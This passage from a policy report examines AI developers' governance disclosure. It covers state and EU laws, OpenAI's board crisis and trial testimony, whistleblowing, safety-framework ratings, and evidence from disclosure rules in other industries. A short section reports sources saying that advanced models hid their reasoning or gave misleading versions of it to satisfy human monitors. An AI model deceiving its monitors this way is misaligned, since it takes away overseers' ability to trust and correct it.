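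Critics reply that such laws require only paperwork. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. Earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but the final law requires only a description of how the developer uses third parties. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally favours the law, warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality if officials do not analyse them.

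Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to be vague in the passages that would tell outsiders most about governance. A developer can break a promise that two named executives will sign off every release, but it can hardly break a promise of "appropriate senior review." New York's requirement for detail may help, but only if the regulator rejects frameworks that lack it.

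Companies' public disclosures have some legal value. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict controls, which the state alleges were misleading. If the company had published nothing, the state would have found it harder to argue that anyone was misled. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and a case about past statements can do little to stop an executive's bad decision when it is made. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to build up independent assessment and obtain better information about serious incidents.

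The critics are right about verification, but the state laws have a simpler fault on governance. They require general descriptions when they could require companies to say who can approve or block a release. A company could probably do so in an afternoon, so the rule would be as light and adaptable as the present ones.

The table compares the five instruments as they apply to the largest developers.

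| Instrument | Who is covered | Governance facts | Recipient and timing | Maximum penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Review before release or extensive internal use; internal governance practices | Public, reviewed yearly; state emergency office, usually quarterly, on internal-use risks | $1 million civil penalty |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same subjects "in detail", plus certain owners | Public, reviewed yearly; state financial regulator, quarterly on internal-use risks and every two years on owners | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for ownership filings |
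| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk | AI Office, reviewed yearly; public summaries where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| US securities law | Companies with publicly traded shares | Directors, voting rights, major voting holders, board oversight of risk | Public, at listing, then quarterly, yearly and after major events | Regulator's penalties and investors' lawsuits |
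| White House accord | Six signatories | No publication duty among its four layers | Board committee receives internal and external reports | None |

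## What staff and courts have brought to light

Much of what the public knows about how AI developers make decisions came from employees, journalists and lawsuits rather than legally required disclosures. The fullest account concerns OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and later had to explain the decision under oath.

### Sam Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest, and hundreds of employees signed a letter calling for both men to return. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, publicly backed Altman. By 21 November the board had agreed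 to take him back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

Outsiders could not tell why the board had acted. Staff and investors had just undone a safety check if Altman had hidden something dangerous, but the episode had much less to do with risk if the directors had merely fallen out with him.

### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw an outside review. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 the new board declared its full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and published a short summary of the findings.

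According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" led the old board to dismiss Altman. The firm found that the board had acted within its powers, but hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances, and that the board's original statement accurately described its reasons.

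That last finding means that the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid, not that they were right. The summary gave no example of anything he had said or withheld, so readers could not judge whether he had been candid.

OpenAI did not publish the investigation report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Companies commonly keep such reports private. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained that companies like to use law firms for internal investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the findings. Publishing them is generally not in a company's interests. Anyone relying on the summary in 2024 would reasonably have concluded that the affair had nothing to do with safety.

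### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Because of the lawsuit, the people involved in Altman's dismissal had to answer questions under oath, first in recorded depositions and then at a trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 and one of the directors who dismissed Altman that year, confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). He later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise collapse. Helen Toner, another of those directors, testified that no single incident caused the dismissal and that the board's concerns included Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

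A third director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had believed that OpenAI's non-profit structure would help the company resist investor pressure, but the structure depended on managers keeping the board informed.

The testimony most relevant to systemic risk came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo contained a version of this allegation, so the directors had seen it before they acted. The allegation may still be consistent with WilmerHale's finding, if the directors were troubled by the alleged lie rather than by the model. But OpenAI's summary gave no sign that one of the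 alleged lies was about a safety review.

The allegation is not proven. Murati described her own conversation under penalty of perjury, but she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever had only heard about it from her. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had not checked with the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is sensible, but he was answering a hypothetical, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman skipped the review.

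OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of his company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that it was Musk who had wanted control of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The court did not settle these disputes. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

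A disclosure duty could have revealed part of this sooner. If OpenAI had been required to report every year how many models it had released without a review by its safety board, someone would have had to find out what happened with GPT-4 Turbo and sign their name to the answer. Instead, the jury heard Murati's account two and a half years after the model came out. But no routine report would have included Altman's conversation with Murati or the directors' belief that they could not trust him.

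Toner described another of the board's complaints in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name. OpenAI described this as a temporary arrangement in which Altman had no financial interest, and it had transferred ownership of the fund away from him that spring. On either account, when the fund began in 2021, ordinary ownership disclosure, such as a published list of who owned the company's affiliates, would have told the directors that he owned it.

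### Exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

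Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that would still raise doubts about how the company made its rules. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

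Routine disclosure would have prevented this episode more easily than any of the others. The terms were in standard company documents, so publishing them would have taken no investigation and exposed no trade secrets. A rule requiring developers to publish their standard exit agreements would have revealed the problem without anyone risking their savings, and it might have deterred the company from writing such terms.

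A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. This left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet.

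The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to welcome open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman and cited a newspaper report of the warning.

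OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline, set up after the WilmerHale review. A hotline can help when a middle manager is ignoring a problem, but it is less useful when the complaint is about the people who ultimately run it.

### Legal protection for employees

The signatories had also pointed out that American whistleblower rules mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while much of what worried the signatories in 2024 was legal. SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who do. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the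 problem.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee who made a report every month on what they are doing about it. They must share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard that a release had skipped its safety review would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

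Vague safety frameworks weaken these protections too. A safety employee could report a skipped review as a breach of the Act only if the developer had clearly promised the review in its framework. Otherwise the employee might have to argue that the release posed a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to show.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but the state's general labour law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about illegal activity, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

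The European AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public, though usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but might struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

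Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even if the company has broken no law, and would bar companies from removing that protection by contract. Congress has not yet passed it.

Employees also need to know what their company promises them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. When a company keeps its policy internal, outsiders cannot easily check whether it protects employees, and job applicants cannot easily compare it with other employers' policies.

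### Doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (24 November 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Sources also told her that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

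OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed that employees were having these debates.

Anthropic had already disclosed some of the background. Its August risk report described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers learned from the report that Anthropic had a stronger model than the public did, but not that many people working on such models doubted anyone could release them safely.

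Mills's report does not show how common these doubts are. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' staff, some may not work there, and contented employees have little reason to call a reporter. But others have given similar warnings under their own names. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). A researcher quoted in another Fortune article said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

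An anonymous survey run by an outside body could test that claim, but none of the current laws requires one. A law could also require developers to publish how many employees formally objected to a release and what happened next. But managers might then discourage formal objections to keep the number low, so a survey would probably be more reliable.

### Gaps in the evidence

Because of Musk's lawsuit, the public now knows far more about arguments among OpenAI's leaders than about any at Google DeepMind. That does not mean Google DeepMind is better run, since no wealthy co-founder with a rival company has sued it and put its executives under oath.

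Even at OpenAI, the evidence reflects what the lawyers needed for their case. SecurityWeek reported that the judge told them "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Safety came up mainly when it helped to show whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable mission or whether Altman was honest.

People inside a company can also have strong reasons to keep quiet. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo as a disappearing message because he worried it would leak, and that he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. A junior engineer is unlikely to feel safer speaking up than a co-founder with a seat on the board did.

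Staff should not need courage to tell the public that a developer has closed a safety team. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI had told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which worked on preparing for advanced AI. In February 2026 the journalist Casey Newton reported that the company had also dismantled its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). A developer could publish a quarterly list of its safety teams and the number of staff in each. Outsiders would then learn of closures within three months, though they would still need someone like Campbell to tell them what work had stopped.

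Routine disclosure would also make it easier for insiders to speak up, because they would have to reveal less. If a company certified that every model went through its safety board, an employee who knew of an exception could name the model without handing over private messages or describing the chief executive's character.

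## How much AI developers disclose, and whether ratings change them

Several groups of researchers score AI developers on what they publish, including information about their governance. Most of the scores are low. If a low score embarrassed a company into disclosing more, ratings could achieve some of what a disclosure law is meant to, without waiting for a legislature.

### Governance in safety frameworks

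The most detailed scoring covers developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published one.

The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the subject. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Governance makes up a quarter of the total score and covers who decides, who advises and audits, what the board does, and what the company tells outsiders.

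Anthropic came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38% and OpenAI 35%. Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) all scored lower than the South Korean internet company Naver (18%).

The frameworks contained very little about independent oversight. Eight of the twelve did not mention an executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic's described such a role in detail. Seven, including OpenAI's and Meta's, had nothing on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board committee that oversees risk. These scores cover only what the frameworks mention.

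One criterion measures how well a company describes its governance structure to outsiders. Microsoft scored 90%, and OpenAI, G42, Naver and Amazon scored 75% for describing specific bodies. Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic scored 10%. Google DeepMind had referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or the board's risk management committee. Its 75% score rates this description, so the score would be the same even if the committee had never met or had approved every model with little review. Naver scored only 10% for how it reports risks to senior managers and the board, so a reader cannot tell how the committee would learn of an alarming test result.

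A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, nearly four times the median of 20%. The gap is wider than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, developers score badly on governance mostly by choice. The researchers also warn that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. This could inflate the scores of G42 and Naver.

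### Two broader ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read a file of evidence on each company and award grades from A+ to F. In governance and accountability, one indicator covers the company's legal structure and the other three cover whistleblowing. Anthropic led with a B, and xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The governance grade doesn't cover who can approve or block a release, which the experts consider under safety frameworks.

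The table compares the results for the five companies that both groups rated.

| Company | Governance score for the safety framework, from Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, from the Future of Life Institute | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10, from the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | 4.7 |
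| xAI | 16% | F | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind has the lowest score in the first column and nearly the highest in the last, largely because the raters used different documents. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. The institute also sent companies a survey, in which Google described whistleblowing rules that it had not published as a policy. OpenAI's results differ for a similar reason. It scored 25% for its framework's provisions on speaking up, which did not promise protection from retaliation. A separate public policy does, and the institute gave OpenAI ten out of ten on that point.

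*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives thirteen companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average was about 41. IBM led with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney had 14 each. Only about four of the points directly concern governance:

- how the company organises the staff who build and release the model
- whether any body reviews the model before release
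- whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers
- what commitments it has made to governments

Most of the other indicators concern data, computing power, testing and use. A company could score 96 without disclosing anything on the four governance subjects, so the total score is a poor measure of governance transparency.

### Changes between editions

The transparency index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. But the researchers also made the 2025 test harder, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and writing 55 new ones, so the lower scores do not prove that companies became more secretive. Information that companies stopped publishing is better evidence of this. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its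 training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The AI Safety Index is easier to compare over time, because 35 of its 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition, in December 2025. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C. Meta rose from D to D+, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was just below 2.3, which corresponds to a C+. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic had a C and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum. Anthropic, the highest-graded company, has therefore improved only slightly since then.

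Google DeepMind's disclosure about governance clearly got worse. Version 2.0 of its safety framework named three internal councils that could review its decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell which body would review decisions. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but the August version dropped the promise. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the August version no longer contained them.

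Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they note that internal practice may have stayed the same. SaferAI had published its first ratings in 2024, so both companies made these changes while outsiders were already scoring them. Anthropic also weakened its framework in February 2026 by removing a commitment to pause development unilaterally, but it published extensive reasons that readers could judge for themselves.

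### Did the ratings cause any change?

The best evidence that ratings increase disclosure comes from the 2024 edition of the transparency index. The researchers kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to report on themselves. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and every company rated in both years disclosed something new. Because the request came from the researchers rather than a regulator, the rating itself very probably prompted the disclosures. Some were minor. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human workers to create training data.

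Fourteen companies sent the researchers reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 they contacted did so in 2025. The researchers rated six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents and left out the other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. A company that declines to take part can therefore avoid a bad score, which weakens the pressure to disclose.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes companies' answers to its survey, so the public can now read about whistleblowing rules at Google and Meta that neither company has published in full. The institute's own announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called five companies' participation "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists xAI, which had taken part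 before, among the four that did not.

It is much harder to find a developer that fixed a governance problem because of a poor score. The most likely example is Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. In mid-2025 the institute criticised the industry because only OpenAI had published its full policy, and by June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. The criticism may have helped, but Anthropic had already promised in its safety framework to have a policy on reporting breaches, California's SB 53 had begun to require an internal reporting channel, and the EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, lists publishing such a policy as an example of good practice.

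SB 53's influence is easier to see at Meta, which told the Future of Life Institute that it was drafting rules for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. That wording comes almost directly from the law. The institute itself observes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

OpenAI made a change that the index had recommended, but probably for another reason. In July 2026 the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use by staff. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November do this. But by then the company had faced the Hugging Face break-in and a subpoena from California, either of which would be a stronger reason to act than a C grade in the index.

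Ratings therefore seem able to get companies to disclose information that does them little harm, but there is much less sign that they change who holds power inside those companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, written by the transparency index's researchers, takes a similar view of disclosure in general. It attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. The article suggests that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but gain little from a high one. That does not explain why xAI tied for last place.

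### Can readers trust the scores?

The transparency index has the best evidence of consistent scoring. Two researchers independently judged 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. If they had awarded points at random, at the average rate of 41%, they would have agreed on about 52%. Agreement is easier to reach here because most of the indicators ask whether a company has disclosed a particular fact.

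Stelling and colleagues had one person score governance and two others review the results. They report no rate of agreement, but they publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's B reflects a consensus or an average of an A and a C.

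Some raters also have ties to the companies they rate or to each other. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42's score may be deserved, but a company that takes advice from an organisation will tend to do well on that organisation's criteria. The AI Safety Index borrows its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it looks. One of the transparency index's researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalised the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

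The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index reflects that aim. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. This indicator affects the grade for information sharing, not governance. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

A more serious weakness is that all these ratings depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, though with only a C+, using evidence collected up to 3 June. By that date OpenAI's staff had seen an early warning sign of the Hugging Face attack, but the reviewers could not have known this from public documents. The institute accepts that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

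A company can also raise its score by writing more, without changing how it operates. After seeing their first scores in the 2025 transparency index, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each and gained almost 10 points on average. That is reasonable for an index of disclosure, but a reader who took the total as a measure of safety would mistake the gain for an improvement in safety. The index generally even awards a point to a company that clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

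Companies can score points for promises in their frameworks that they do not keep. xAI's framework tied for the highest score, 75%, on reporting risks to the public. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. They concede that their criteria cannot detect a badly designed process, and that public scoring may encourage companies to make promises for the sake of reputation. They argue that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so one that contains little information deserves a low score even if the company is careful in private. This is a good reason to use the scores as a measure of transparency, but not as a measure of risk.

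The Future of Life Institute tries to account for broken promises by grading companies' records as well as their policies. Meta received full marks for its written protections against retaliation, but reviewers marked it down, citing an emergency arbitration ruling it had obtained against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director. The ruling barred her from promoting her memoir about Meta or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers could cite the dispute only because it had become public, so a company that silenced its critics without publicity might have kept the higher grade.

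## Evidence from disclosure rules in other industries

California's SB 53 has applied to AI developers for less than a year, too short a time to measure whether it reduces harm. Mines, factories, restaurants and hospitals have worked under disclosure rules for much longer, and researchers have compared organisations that had to disclose with similar ones that did not. Most of the evidence about physical safety comes from rules that publicise safety records or harm. Disclosures about ownership and governance are closer to what an AI developer would disclose, but researchers have mostly judged the rules requiring them by share prices and compliance.

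### Publicising inspectors' findings

In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Congress responded by adding a clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial services. The clause required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their American mines' safety records in their financial reports, listing deaths, serious citations from inspectors and proposed fines. The government's mine-safety agency had published such records on its website since 2000, so the law changed only where people could find them.

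Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Their data on citations covered 2,726 disclosing mines and 23,533 others. They measured how much each group changed after the disclosure law, assuming both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Relative to the other mines, the disclosing mines received 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries. But coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

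The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the law. They had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine and followed similar accidents. This makes public anger after a disaster a less likely explanation. Inspectors may instead have been more lenient with companies whose serious citations investors would now see. They would then have recorded more minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, but Christensen and colleagues found no such increase.

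The safety records were already public, but few people visited the agency's website, which listed mines one by one, often under the name of a subsidiary. The financial report put a company's whole record in one place, and top managers had to certify it. When a company reported that an inspector had found an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Pressure from investors may therefore explain part of the improvement in safety, and managers' embarrassment may explain some of the rest.

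OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, publicised violations more directly. From 2009 it issued a press release about any case with a fine of at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine led to publicity. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others, and found that the others complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

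The evidence suggests employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes in an article about the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. In both mining and other workplaces, government inspectors established the facts, so a company could not improve its published record by describing itself more favourably.

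### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades, which began in 1998, became the best-known example of successful disclosure. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20% compared with the rest of California. They also found that inspection scores rose and customers paid more attention to hygiene. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted grades, and Fung and colleagues treated Los Angeles as a model for other disclosure policies.

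Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation for the fall in illness. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995. Infections then fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

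Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had also introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of about the same size. When they used that region as the comparison group and allowed food poisoning to follow a different trend from other digestive illnesses, the effect of the Los Angeles grades disappeared. They did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers.

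Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that Los Angeles improved relative to central and northern California, but agree that it did not improve significantly relative to the rest of the south. They suggest the grades may have had benefits beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reply that the decline began four years before the grades and occurred across ten counties. The outbreak fits that timing much better.

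Seattle and surrounding King County provided a fairer test in 2017, when officials introduced restaurant grades in four areas, one after another, in random order. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) reports that areas with grades had slightly more food poisoning, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The results are compatible with a fall of up to 7% in reported illness, but not with a fall of 20%. The county's own inspectors recorded fewer serious violations, but independent inspectors who issued no grades found no clear improvement in the kitchens, which suggests that grading had made the county's inspectors more lenient.

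A study of New York City is more favourable. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, which would compound to about 24% over five years. The King County trial lasted little more than a year, so it could have missed such a gradual improvement. But New York did not introduce its grades at random, and something else may have changed in the city, as it had in Los Angeles.

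Diners seem to respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores relative to those with higher ones. An alert about poor conditions reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one.

The scores themselves may be the bigger weakness. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which covers more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable. Under voluntary schemes, grades can also go unpublished. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to have their grade posted online, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections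 led to a posted grade. If customers treated silence as bad news, as economists argue, the figure should have been much higher.

### Figures that organisations can influence

American factories have reported their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, since the late 1980s. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. However, the factories estimate their own figures, and the rule took effect nationwide at once, which left researchers without a good comparison group. Other pollution laws also became stricter in those years.

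Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' self-reported emissions with readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). When factories reported large drops, the monitors did not always show matching ones. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) examined a similar programme in Massachusetts, where factories did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a threshold amount. She estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline could have come from factories that fell below the threshold and stopped reporting. Pollution probably fell, but by less than the published totals suggest.

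Surgeons can improve their published results by turning away the patients most likely to die. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can still select patients this way because they can see risks that are missing from the data.

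Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this by following elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. After publication began, bypass operations on these patients increased in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states, but the entire increase was among healthier patients.

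Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis and did not change significantly in another. One benefit of the reports was that severely ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough sign of quality. The study covers only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved later. Earlier research had found dramatic improvements in New York, but it counted only patients who had the operation, not those surgeons turned away.

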